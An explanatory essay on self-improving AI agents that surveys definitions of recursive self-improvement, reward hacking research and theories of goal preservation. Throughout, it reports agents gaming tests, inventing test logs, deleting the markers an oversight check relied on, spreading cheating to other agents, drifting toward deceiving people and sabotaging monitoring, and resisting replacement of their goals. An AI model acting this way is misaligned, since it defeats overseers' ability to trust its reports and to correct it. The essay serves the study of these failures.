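# How self-improving AI agents can amplify a harmful goal, how fast the harm can grow, and what might stop it

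## What a self-improving agent is and how it comes to have a harmful goal

A self-improving AI agent is software, built around an AI model, that carries out tasks and changes itself to do later tasks better. Most of the changes are small, such as a note about what went wrong last time or a script saved for reuse. Companies build such agents because they become more useful the longer they work. Self-improvement works just as well when the goal is harmful. Someone may have chosen the harmful goal on purpose or written a sensible goal badly, or the goal may have emerged without anyone writing it.

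Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts over many steps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a loop in which the system observes its surroundings (a file, a web page, the output of a program), chooses an action, and repeats this until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers one question and halts is not an agent by this definition, but it becomes one when a developer puts it in a loop with a memory and tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent's goal is whatever result its actions keep pushing towards, which can differ from the instruction it was given. This use of "goal" leaves open whether software can want things.

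### Four parts and one update rule

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent into four parts that can change. The model is the trained network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. The memory holds records of earlier tasks. The tools are programs the agent can run, including ones it wrote or found online. The workflow is the order in which the agent does things and, in a team of agents, which agent does what. Developers call everything around the model the harness. The harness is mostly text and ordinary code, so an agent with access to its own files can edit it.

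Shao and colleagues write the four parts together as θ. The agent takes on a task and leaves behind a trajectory, τ, which is the list of situations it met and actions it took. It then gets feedback, r, either from outside (a test passes, a customer complains) or from its own assessment of how things went. An update rule, f, turns the old parts into new ones:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The agent does its next task with θ′, and the rule runs again. The designer's job is to find an f that maximizes the agent's total score over many tasks, where the score usually measures performance.

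Suppose a small firm has an agent that copies suppliers' invoices into a spreadsheet. One supplier writes dates with the day first, but the agent reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. The accounting program rejects the entry because the invoice appears to be older than the order. The agent's steps are τ and the rejection is r. The update rule might then add a line to memory saying that this supplier puts the day first, save a script that converts the dates (a new tool), or add a workflow step that compares every invoice with its order. The model does not change unless the firm also retrains it on the corrected invoices. Next month, the program accepts the supplier's invoice.

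That example is harmless, but the rule uses only τ and r, so if the accounting program had accepted the wrong date, the agent could have saved the wrong lesson just as easily. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator determines what "better" means. Whether people are better off affects the process only as far as the evaluator detects it.

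The changes also differ in how long they last. In Chen and colleagues' ordering, a corrected draft disappears when the task ends, a temporary adjustment to the weights lasts for a session, and changes to notes, tools and other parts of the harness pile up indefinitely. A bad lesson in the harness therefore carries over to the next task, though a person who thinks to look can open the file and read it.

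### Building a successor

Some AI systems help build new AI, unlike the invoice agent, which only gets better at invoices. Their work goes into the next model, and the agent that did the work need not change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses the term AI R&D automation for handing research work over to AI in this way. Agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude was leading 26% of model research and development by September 2026, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). "Leading" meant that Claude could do most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

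Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more. Writers do not agree on how strong the loop has to be, or how free of people, before it deserves the name. A research note from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sorts the main usages:

- Any feedback from AI to better AI counts. METR lists the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong here. On this reading RSI is old news: as the computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press, whose story Fortune carried, people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.
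- The feedback has to be strong enough to make progress speed up. Nathan Lambert takes this view in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. The loop must be closed, each round must bring a bigger gain than the last, and friction must not eat the gains. He expects friction to win, and calls what the laboratories actually have "lossy self-improvement".
- The AI has to do the whole job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". AISI's primer uses the term in much the same way, and so does the news site Axios, where Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, explains it as building better versions "without human guidance".

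*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects usages of the term (RSI) going back to 1965. Even a single writer can need more than one meaning. In a newsletter included in the collection, Clark distinguishes "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI designs its successor alone, from "prosaic" RSI, in which the laboratories' own productivity compounds.

"Recursive self-improvement" also has an older, narrower meaning. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase, used it in 2008 to mean a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Few recent writers use it that way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the loop as something that agents, people, automated tests and computers can form together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research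 system, including human researchers, on the grounds that a loop can be tight with many people in it and that a highly autonomous loop achieves little if its results fail evaluation.

Another way to classify self-improvement is by whether the update rule f itself changes. In the invoice example, only θ changes, so the agent learns about dates but does not get better at learning. Roman Yampolskiy calls improvement within a fixed framework "weak" RSI and expects diminishing returns from it. He calls it "strong" RSI when the mechanism of improvement also gets better. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this classification to current systems.

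In practice, a system can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that full automation of AI research need not make progress accelerate, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" leaves out this possibility. Progress can also accelerate while people are still involved, as long as the acceleration can continue without more of them. The economists therefore drop "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and look for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

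For harmful goals, it is often more useful to know who checks the changes. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The group soon found that it had to define the term. One puzzling case was an AI that does all the work while people approve each step. A strict definition might exclude this case, but Conitzer fears that the people will stop understanding what they approve and let the process run because the AI argues that it is safe.

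Chen and colleagues grade systems by this kind of oversight: a person reviews every change, only audits the results of an automatic check, or is absent. Nearly all the research they surveyed falls in the middle grade. The grade has little to do with how advanced the system is. A harmful goal can take hold even in an ordinary agent like the small firm's invoice agent, which meets none of the stricter definitions of RSI but improves itself with no human check if nobody ever reads its notes.

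### Where the harmful goal comes from

The most obvious source of a harmful goal is misuse, where a person wants the agent to do harm. Suppose a fraudster tells an agent to talk pensioners out of their savings and lets it keep notes on what worked, with the money received as feedback. The same rule that fixed the dates now improves the fraud, as the fraudster intended.

In other cases the person means well but writes the goal badly. People can't give an agent "what we want" directly, so they give it a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what they want. The goal is mis-specified when the target differs from what they want. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the proxy in a way its author did not want. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty,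 so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test, and agents could report the fault instead. Under these instructions, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When the instructions kept that rule but added a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did.

An agent can also acquire a goal that nobody wrote. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that saves its past cases in memory. Refunds tend to go with positive feedback, so the agent starts offering refunds to customers who never asked for one. They call this kind of failure in self-improvement "misevolution", and they found it in agents built on several leading models. The refund case is partly another example of a badly written goal, since customer feedback was a poor proxy for the shop's interests. But a person looking for the fault would have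 to check what the agent has saved, because its instructions may be reasonable.

Agents can also learn to cheat from other agents. Vaid let teams share a record of one another's submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models' weights never changed. Marking cheats as rejected only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

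It is unclear whether these agents picked up a goal. Vaid suggests that the accepted cheat may have worked as permission, or may only have given the agents a method, in the form of working code for a test that no correct program could pass. If the method explains most of the cheating, the agents had the same goal as before and had found a way to reach it. The habit lasted within a conversation but mostly did not pass to a fresh agent through notes, at least in this one kind of task. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

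Misuse and bad specification can occur in the same case, because people who intend harm also have to specify their goals. Suppose an extortionist wants to force one company to pay. He tells an agent to disrupt the company's computers and scores it by how many computers it reaches. Computers outside the company also raise the score, so the agent spreads to a supplier's systems and then to a hospital's. For the extortionist, a disaster that draws in the police of several countries is worse than no attack. Like the careless manager, he has given the agent a goal that leads to damage he did not want, but their situations differ in a way that matters for safeguards. A manager who sees the damage can ask for help in stopping the agent, while the extortionist has reasons to keep quiet and may have made the agent hard for others to stop.

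What an agent learns from experience can also make it easier to misuse. Shao and colleagues tested one computer-using agent that refused harmful instructions at first but carried them out after it had trained itself.

### Two clocks

How much damage a harmful goal does depends partly on how fast the agent's abilities grow. Researchers usually express this growth as a doubling time, such as the time it takes for the length of task an agent can finish to double, and so far they have measured it in months. The damage also depends on how fast harm spreads once harmful activity has begun. This happens over hours and days, so the response time, from the start of the activity until somebody stops it, matters too.

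Harmful behaviour can spread without any model becoming more capable, as another of Vaid's experiments showed. Each network of 256 agents contained one planted cheater, and every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Where the honest agents gave no warning, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On the next problem, however, every agent followed the rule. A company can also spend months making a model more capable without that model harming anyone in the meantime. A review before each new model's release works on the scale of months, and it does nothing about an agent that is already loose in somebody's network.

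An agent that updates its memory and tools after every task can change during an incident, while people are still trying to stop it. Those changes are probably small compared with the changes a new model brings, but the people responding would face an agent somewhat different from the one present at the start.

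## Why a badly specified goal does more harm in a more capable agent

A badly specified goal may do no harm in a weak agent, because the agent can't exploit the flaw. Suppose the small firm scores its invoice agent by the number of invoices the accounting program accepts. If the agent can only fill in the spreadsheet, it can raise its score only by reading the invoices correctly. If it can also edit the order records, it can raise the same score by changing the date of an order so that the invoice no longer looks too old.

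Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Before 2025, researchers used proofs and fairly small experiments to study when this happens and how the damage grows. Since then they have tested much more capable models, with more mixed results.

### What the goal leaves out

Optimisation is the search for whatever raises a score, and a more capable agent can carry that search further. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled what happens when the score covers only part of what a person cares about. The person values L features of the world, and more of any feature is better, but the score they give a robot includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are finite, so at some point the robot can get more of one feature only by reducing another. Each feature also has a minimum level.

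Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from the score is at its lowest possible value. If a missing feature were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature the score includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

That may be harmless if the floor is harmless. The second theorem gives two conditions that together make it harmful. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one feature missing from the score must have a low enough floor. For any level of well-being the person names, some floor is low enough to guarantee that full optimisation leaves her below that level, whichever features she puts in the score and whatever method the robot uses. The first condition is also necessary, because without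 it a robot can maximise some incomplete scores without that loss.

Diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition. More exactly, the benefit of an extra unit of each feature, divided by its cost in resources, must never rise and must shrink towards zero as the feature grows. (Benefits and costs must also simply add up across features, and no feature may become almost free.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Resources are limited, so the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path through these formulas, which starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. None of the four values can fall below zero.

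| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the score and the total value rise together, so the designers would have good reason to trust the score. The last step adds 0.14 to the score but takes 2 from the features the score omits. An optimiser too weak to get past the second row would only have increased the total value.

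In the model, there are two ways to avoid this harm. The robot could leave every feature outside its score unchanged, but that restriction is hard to build for features nobody has listed. Or the person could regularly check the state of the world and write a new score. If the robot wastes nothing, a score built from the features that currently matter most to her, relative to the resources they require, makes her better off, but only near the state for which she wrote it. An agent that changes the world faster would leave that region sooner, so she would have to check more often.

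### The over-optimisation curve

The theorems describe where optimisation ends. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens on the way there. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" model stood in for people, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models to predict its preferences. A language model then wrote n answers to the same prompt, and the proxy picked the one it scored highest. The larger n is, the harder the selection pushes against the proxy. They measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's ordinary ones by a distance d, where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true value, meaning the gold model's score, followed a simple curve:

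true value = d(a − b·d)

Here a reflects how much good the first bit of selection does, and b how quickly the proxy stops being a useful guide. Take a = 1 and b = 0.1:

| Distance d | True value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

The true value peaks at d = a/(2b) = 5 and falls back to zero at d = a/b = 10. Beyond that, the chosen answers are worse than ones picked at random. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so a person who sees only that score would not notice that the true value had peaked or that it was falling.

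These values of a and b are only illustrative. Reaching d = 5 in this way would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, or d ≈ 3.2. But they chose the form of the curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they extended the experiment to 60,000 to test it.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two faults in the proxy. The first is noise. If half of the variation in scores is random, about half of a top answer's apparent advantage is luck. Noise of this kind wastes effort but doesn't make the result worse. The second, more serious fault is that the proxy learned from ordinary answers, while selection leads to unusual ones. If longer answers were better in the training examples, the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. They think this second fault mostly accounts for b.

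Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to raise the score, produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula, d(a − b·log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate proxy model.

In one experiment, a more capable model did not widen the gap between proxy and true value. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gave better answers, but the gap was almost the same for both, and the true value peaked at almost the same distance from each model's starting point. The gap depended on how far optimisation had gone and how good the proxy was. However, they tested only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. They warned that the relationship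 they found might break down for models that could.

### Harm that arrives suddenly

As an agent becomes more capable, the harm from a badly specified goal may increase suddenly, without the warning a gradual increase would give. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for agents in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and a video game. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks, but in some cases by training them longer or giving them finer control or better information. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it fell abruptly, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

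In the traffic simulation, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a motorway. The designers want short journeys but reward average speed, which seems nearly equivalent. Agents with smaller networks merge and slow the other cars slightly, but those with larger networks stop on the ramp and stay there. The many cars on the motorway no longer have to brake, so average speed rises, but the people on the ramp never reach their destinations. Tests on the smaller networks would have made the agent look safe. In most of the nine cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so checking the correlation would not have caught the problem either.

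More capability did not always hurt. In the video game, one reward was for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, but the true goal was to score points. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points, though some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start.

The flaw in a score can also be small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses scores that give some credit for useful steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. In a simplified version of its example, an agent earns 100 points for finishing a job and must then wait 1,000 steps before it can start another. It also earns 5 points for every step it spends holding the tools for the job. Doing the job earns only about 0.1 points a step, so the highest-scoring strategy is to hold the tools and never do the job, though a less capable agent might not work that out.

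### What current models do

Each agent in Pan and colleagues' simulations learned a single task. Current agents handle thousands of tasks, and they can read and run code, sometimes including the code that grades them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score rewards the wrong thing, as in the traffic simulation. In the second, the score is reasonable but a gap in the environment lets the agent skip the work, and fixing the score does not close that gap. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that the cause is structural, so patching one hack after another will not end the problem. It cites a former lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, who warns that better tools make a model more useful but also give it more ways to get a score it has not earned.

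METR has measured how large the gap can be. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half its attempts. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. The time horizon was about 11 hours (range 5 to 40) when cheating attempts counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR did not regard either figure as a robust measurement. By these figures, someone who counted the cheating as success would have overestimated the model's time horizon more than twentyfold.

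*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games, and most of them hacked more often as the games got harder. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced the hacking but didn't end it. People tend to give harder work to more capable agents, so an agent that behaves well on its current tasks may cheat on the harder ones it gets later.

Reward hacking in training may also spread into other kinds of misbehaviour. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, describes a 2025 study by Anthropic. Models that learned to hack their rewards became far more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model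 during training that the hacking was allowed worked better. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this helps and that it has gaps.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) also reports a more modest kind of spread. Small models that had learned to cheat on one kind of puzzle also cheated on ordinary programming problems. On a harder set of these problems, the highest rate of cheating was 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. This result supports the claim that cheating can carry over to other coding tasks, but not that it leads to sabotage.

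### An agent that selects its own changes

A self-improving agent applies this kind of selection to itself. It tries a change, scores the result and keeps the change if the score goes up. This amounts to choosing the best of n versions of its own parts, and n grows with every round. Suppose an agent considers 100 changes, of which 20 really help, by up to 3 points each, and one exploits a fault in the test and adds 30. If the agent keeps the highest-scoring change, it keeps the exploit, and the next round builds on it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that the mechanism is the same whether the loop updates weights, picks among outputs or rewrites saved text.

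*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own harness while the model stays the same. Each round starts from a version of the agent in an archive, and versions with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. The chosen version studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new version then takes a coding test and, if it can still edit code, joins the archive. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems in one benchmark, up from 20%. Most of this was real improvement, since the new harness also helped when the researchers put different models inside it.

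The trouble came in a side experiment that tested whether self-improvement could stop the agent from inventing test results. During long tasks, the agent sometimes wrote a log of tests it had never run, complete with passing results. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later treated its invented log as evidence that its code worked. For the experiment, the researchers had the agent's code leave a marker whenever it really used a tool, and they wrote a check that used the markers to detect invented tool use.

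One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by fixing part of the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it had removed the markers that the check looked for, against an explicit instruction, and left the underlying problem in place. It was the best version to build on if judged by score alone. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agent while it modified itself, and they report that gaming was more frequent when they did not. They caught this case because the archive records every change.

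An earlier Sakana AI system that searched for faster code for graphics chips had a similar problem. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of the system's results were bogus because it had found a way to cheat the evaluation.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), self-improving agents could reach answers left over from earlier tests. Across six sets of tasks, every run that used those answers reported a score of 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The score could no longer separate a good skill from a poor one, so the agents had nothing left to learn from. An early version of the work by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked at agents that repeatedly rewrite a program and test each version. On one benchmark, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the proxy without improving performance on the real task, compared with 46.8% on another.

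The loop can also run through a company's training process, across several models. Rogero describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The company trained on those answers, and several models became fixated on goblins. This fixation was silly and easy to notice, but a preference for something like overstating success might have been harder to notice.

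A high score can be misleading even when an agent earns it without cheating. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. Some of the agents also tried to game the task, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best legitimate method on a full-size production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The method suited the particular models and data the agents had worked with.

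Two other studies from 2026 show that selecting agents by score does not always make them cheat more. One of them, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), followed successive versions of an agent that rewrote its own harness. Reward hacking fell from 55% in the first version to 39% in a middle one and 32% in a later one, measured on a kind of task that was not used for selection. The rate with a harness designed by people was 39%. The study could not establish which rewrites caused the drop. The result is evidence against the idea that self-improvement always amplifies a flaw, but an agent that cheats in about a third of cases is still unsafe.

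The other study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used more safeguards. Its agents trained other models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and bias. A separate program scored the results, another AI read the agents' code before it ran, and one test stayed hidden throughout. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on the hidden test. The agents were improving other models, not themselves, but a self-improving agent could work under the same safeguards if it could not change the evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine lacked that protection when it could delete the markers.

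### Do more capable models understand the goal better?

All of this may seem to underrate what current models understand. The network in the traffic simulation had no idea what a commute was for. A modern language model does, in the sense that it can explain why stopping on the ramp would be absurd. Perhaps a more capable agent will see what the author of a clumsy goal meant and do that instead. (This is no comfort where the author means harm, since an agent that understands a fraudster better is more useful for fraud.)

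Some evidence suggests that more capable models cheat less. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems with opportunities to cheat, Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of the tasks and never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated most often, 13.9% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 also fits this pattern, having reported the faulty test every time in one part of Vaid's experiments. But *EvilGenie* used a fixed set of problems, and a stronger model has less reason to cheat on a problem it can solve. The study could not rule out that stronger models cheat on harder tasks instead.

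Other evidence suggests that models exploit badly specified goals even when they understand what was intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited faults in the scoring code, yet disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them. Stating the intention in the prompt did not reliably help. In a METR comparison that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended. Asking the model not to reward hack lowered the rate only to 70%. Rogero also describes work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which the user's wishes conflicted with what the grader would reward. OpenAI's o3 model increasingly favoured the grader as training went on. Training that rewards high scores can evidently lead a model to act against what it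 understands the user to want.

Comparisons across many models give mixed results on whether more capable models do more reward hacking. According to Rogero, *SpecBench* found less reward hacking in more capable models. Two other studies found more, except in Claude in one study and GPT in the other. Because the exceptions differ, it is hard to attribute them to any single company's training.

These studies mostly count how often models cheat, but the harm also depends on how much damage each case can do. An agent that cheats half as often as its predecessor could still do more damage if it had much wider access. *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects more than 3,000 examples from ordinary use, ranging from small annoyances to losses of thousands of dollars. It argues that the losses are small only because people still hand over only small tasks. Rogero's cases range from a simulated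 boat that circled for bonus points instead of racing to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

A falling rate of cheating would also be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since a company that notices open cheating would probably notice worse behavior too. If later models show much less cheating, they may have improved, or they may have learned to avoid detection. METR says telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal pre-release evaluation does not provide.

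## What an agent carries over when it changes itself

An agent that changes itself may or may not keep a harmful goal. Theorists have mostly expected capable agents to keep their goals on purpose. Experiments on today's much less capable agents have found a less deliberate process, in which saved habits and procedures persist while the caution that developers trained into the model often wears away.

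### The argument for goal preservation

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the standard argument that an agent able to change itself will tend to protect its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro expected this tendency in advanced AI systems of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracted it. Suppose a chess program can rewrite its own code. It has a strong reason to make its search faster, because a faster search would win it more games for as long as it runs. A rewrite that gave it the goal of winning at draughts would last just as long, but its future self would neglect chess. The program judges both rewrites while its goal is still chess, so it rejects the draughts version and keeps its goal.

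This reasoning applies to harmful goals as well as good ones. An agent whose goal is to trick pensioners out of their savings would have the same reason to keep that goal when it changes itself.

The argument requires that the agent choose actions by their expected effect on its goal, including actions that change the agent itself. The agent must also foresee how a change will affect what it does later, and its goal must be clear enough to check a proposed change against. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, an edited transcript of his talk on the paper, accepts that designers may leave the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm. He expects a self-improving agent to extract the goal and write it as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is, because its future versions might otherwise be unable to identify what to preserve.

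Omohundro's reason for expecting such orderly behaviour comes from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles for ever, using up fuel without ending up better off by its own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids losses like this only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Competitors push people and companies towards consistency by exploiting their mistakes, but this corrects only the mistakes that competitors have found. Omohundro thinks an agent that can inspect its own design would also fix weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, provided the repair doesn't take too many resources. His argument for consistency is stronger for an agent at the end of a long process of self-improvement than for one that has only just begun.

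In the talk, Omohundro also described three exceptional cases in which an agent would change its utility function. An agent might have the peculiar goal that its own stored utility function should read zero. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. More plausibly, an agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and show this to its opponent to make its threats believable.

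### When a self-modifying agent keeps its goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when Omohundro's argument holds. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function or policy that the agent will use at the next step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. The agent can change itself in almost any way at any time, which exaggerates what real agents can do. But an agent that leaves its goal alone under these conditions would also do so if it had fewer opportunities to change it.

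At each step the utility function gives a number u between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The sum can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

An agent that can change itself could estimate this sum in several ways, because it could judge the future by its present utility function or by a later one, and it could predict its own behaviour with or without the change. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

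- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and also predicts how the change will alter its behaviour.

Their example is a chess agent that finds a bug in the program through which it enters its moves. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that gives 1 whatever happens. Suppose the agent would win 60 of its next 100 games if it left itself alone. After the replacement it would win only 10, because its future self would have no reason to try. If a win is worth 1 point and the agent doesn't discount, the three kinds of agent compare the options like this:

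| Agent | Leaving the goal alone | Replacing the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 60 | 10 | Leaves it alone |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of the result in each row. A hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a permanent perfect score. It then stops pursuing its original goal, harmful or not, but in the worst case its only aim is to survive so it can keep the score, and people might struggle to stop it. An ignorant agent rates the options equally, so it may wreck its own goal by accident.

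The proof shows that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, in every situation it actually reaches. The agent can still make changes that keep its choices equally good, such as computing them faster. An earlier proof by Bill Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification, while Everitt and colleagues show that all optimal policies are harmless in this sense.

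Omohundro's argument therefore works for agents that anticipate the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their current goal. The proof also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change will do, which Everitt and colleagues want to relax next. The proof covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report victories that never happened.

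Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent is what a designer would want if the goal is good, but that the same agent will resist if the designer got the goal wrong and tries to replace it. They add that an agent meant to learn what people value by revising its utility function would have a reason to switch the learning off.

### A reason not to improve

Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to keep such systems from improving themselves, because an agent would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) starts from the same idea that agents protect their goals but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a more capable successor threatens the AI that builds it in much the same way as advanced AI threatens people. He claims that an AI able to improve itself has reason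 to fear the result, that it will probably recognise this in time, and that several such AIs could hold back progress together. He uses words like "fear" as metaphors for how such a system would act.

The AI has reason to fear its successor because it can't be sure the successor will share its goal. Suppose an AI whose score counts the paper clips it makes trains a better AI and gives it a copy of the same score. The copy counts only the clips the successor makes, so the two compete for steel. Linking both to one shared score doesn't solve the problem, because training may not instil the goal the score describes. Salib cites an agent that was rewarded in training for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the agent learned to collect every key it found. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. An AI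 rewarded for making paper clips might likewise come to value bending wire, while its successor comes to value casting metal. To pass on its real goal, the AI would first have to find that goal among billions of parameters, which nobody knew how to do when Salib wrote.

Salib's argument is good when applied to training a new model. It is weaker for changes to notes, tools and workflows, because an agent can read, test and undo them. Many of today's self-improving agents change only those parts. Salib does consider two other ways to avoid retraining. He thinks exact copies might compete with one another if each copy's goal refers to itself, and he regards faster hardware as a limited and fairly low-risk improvement.

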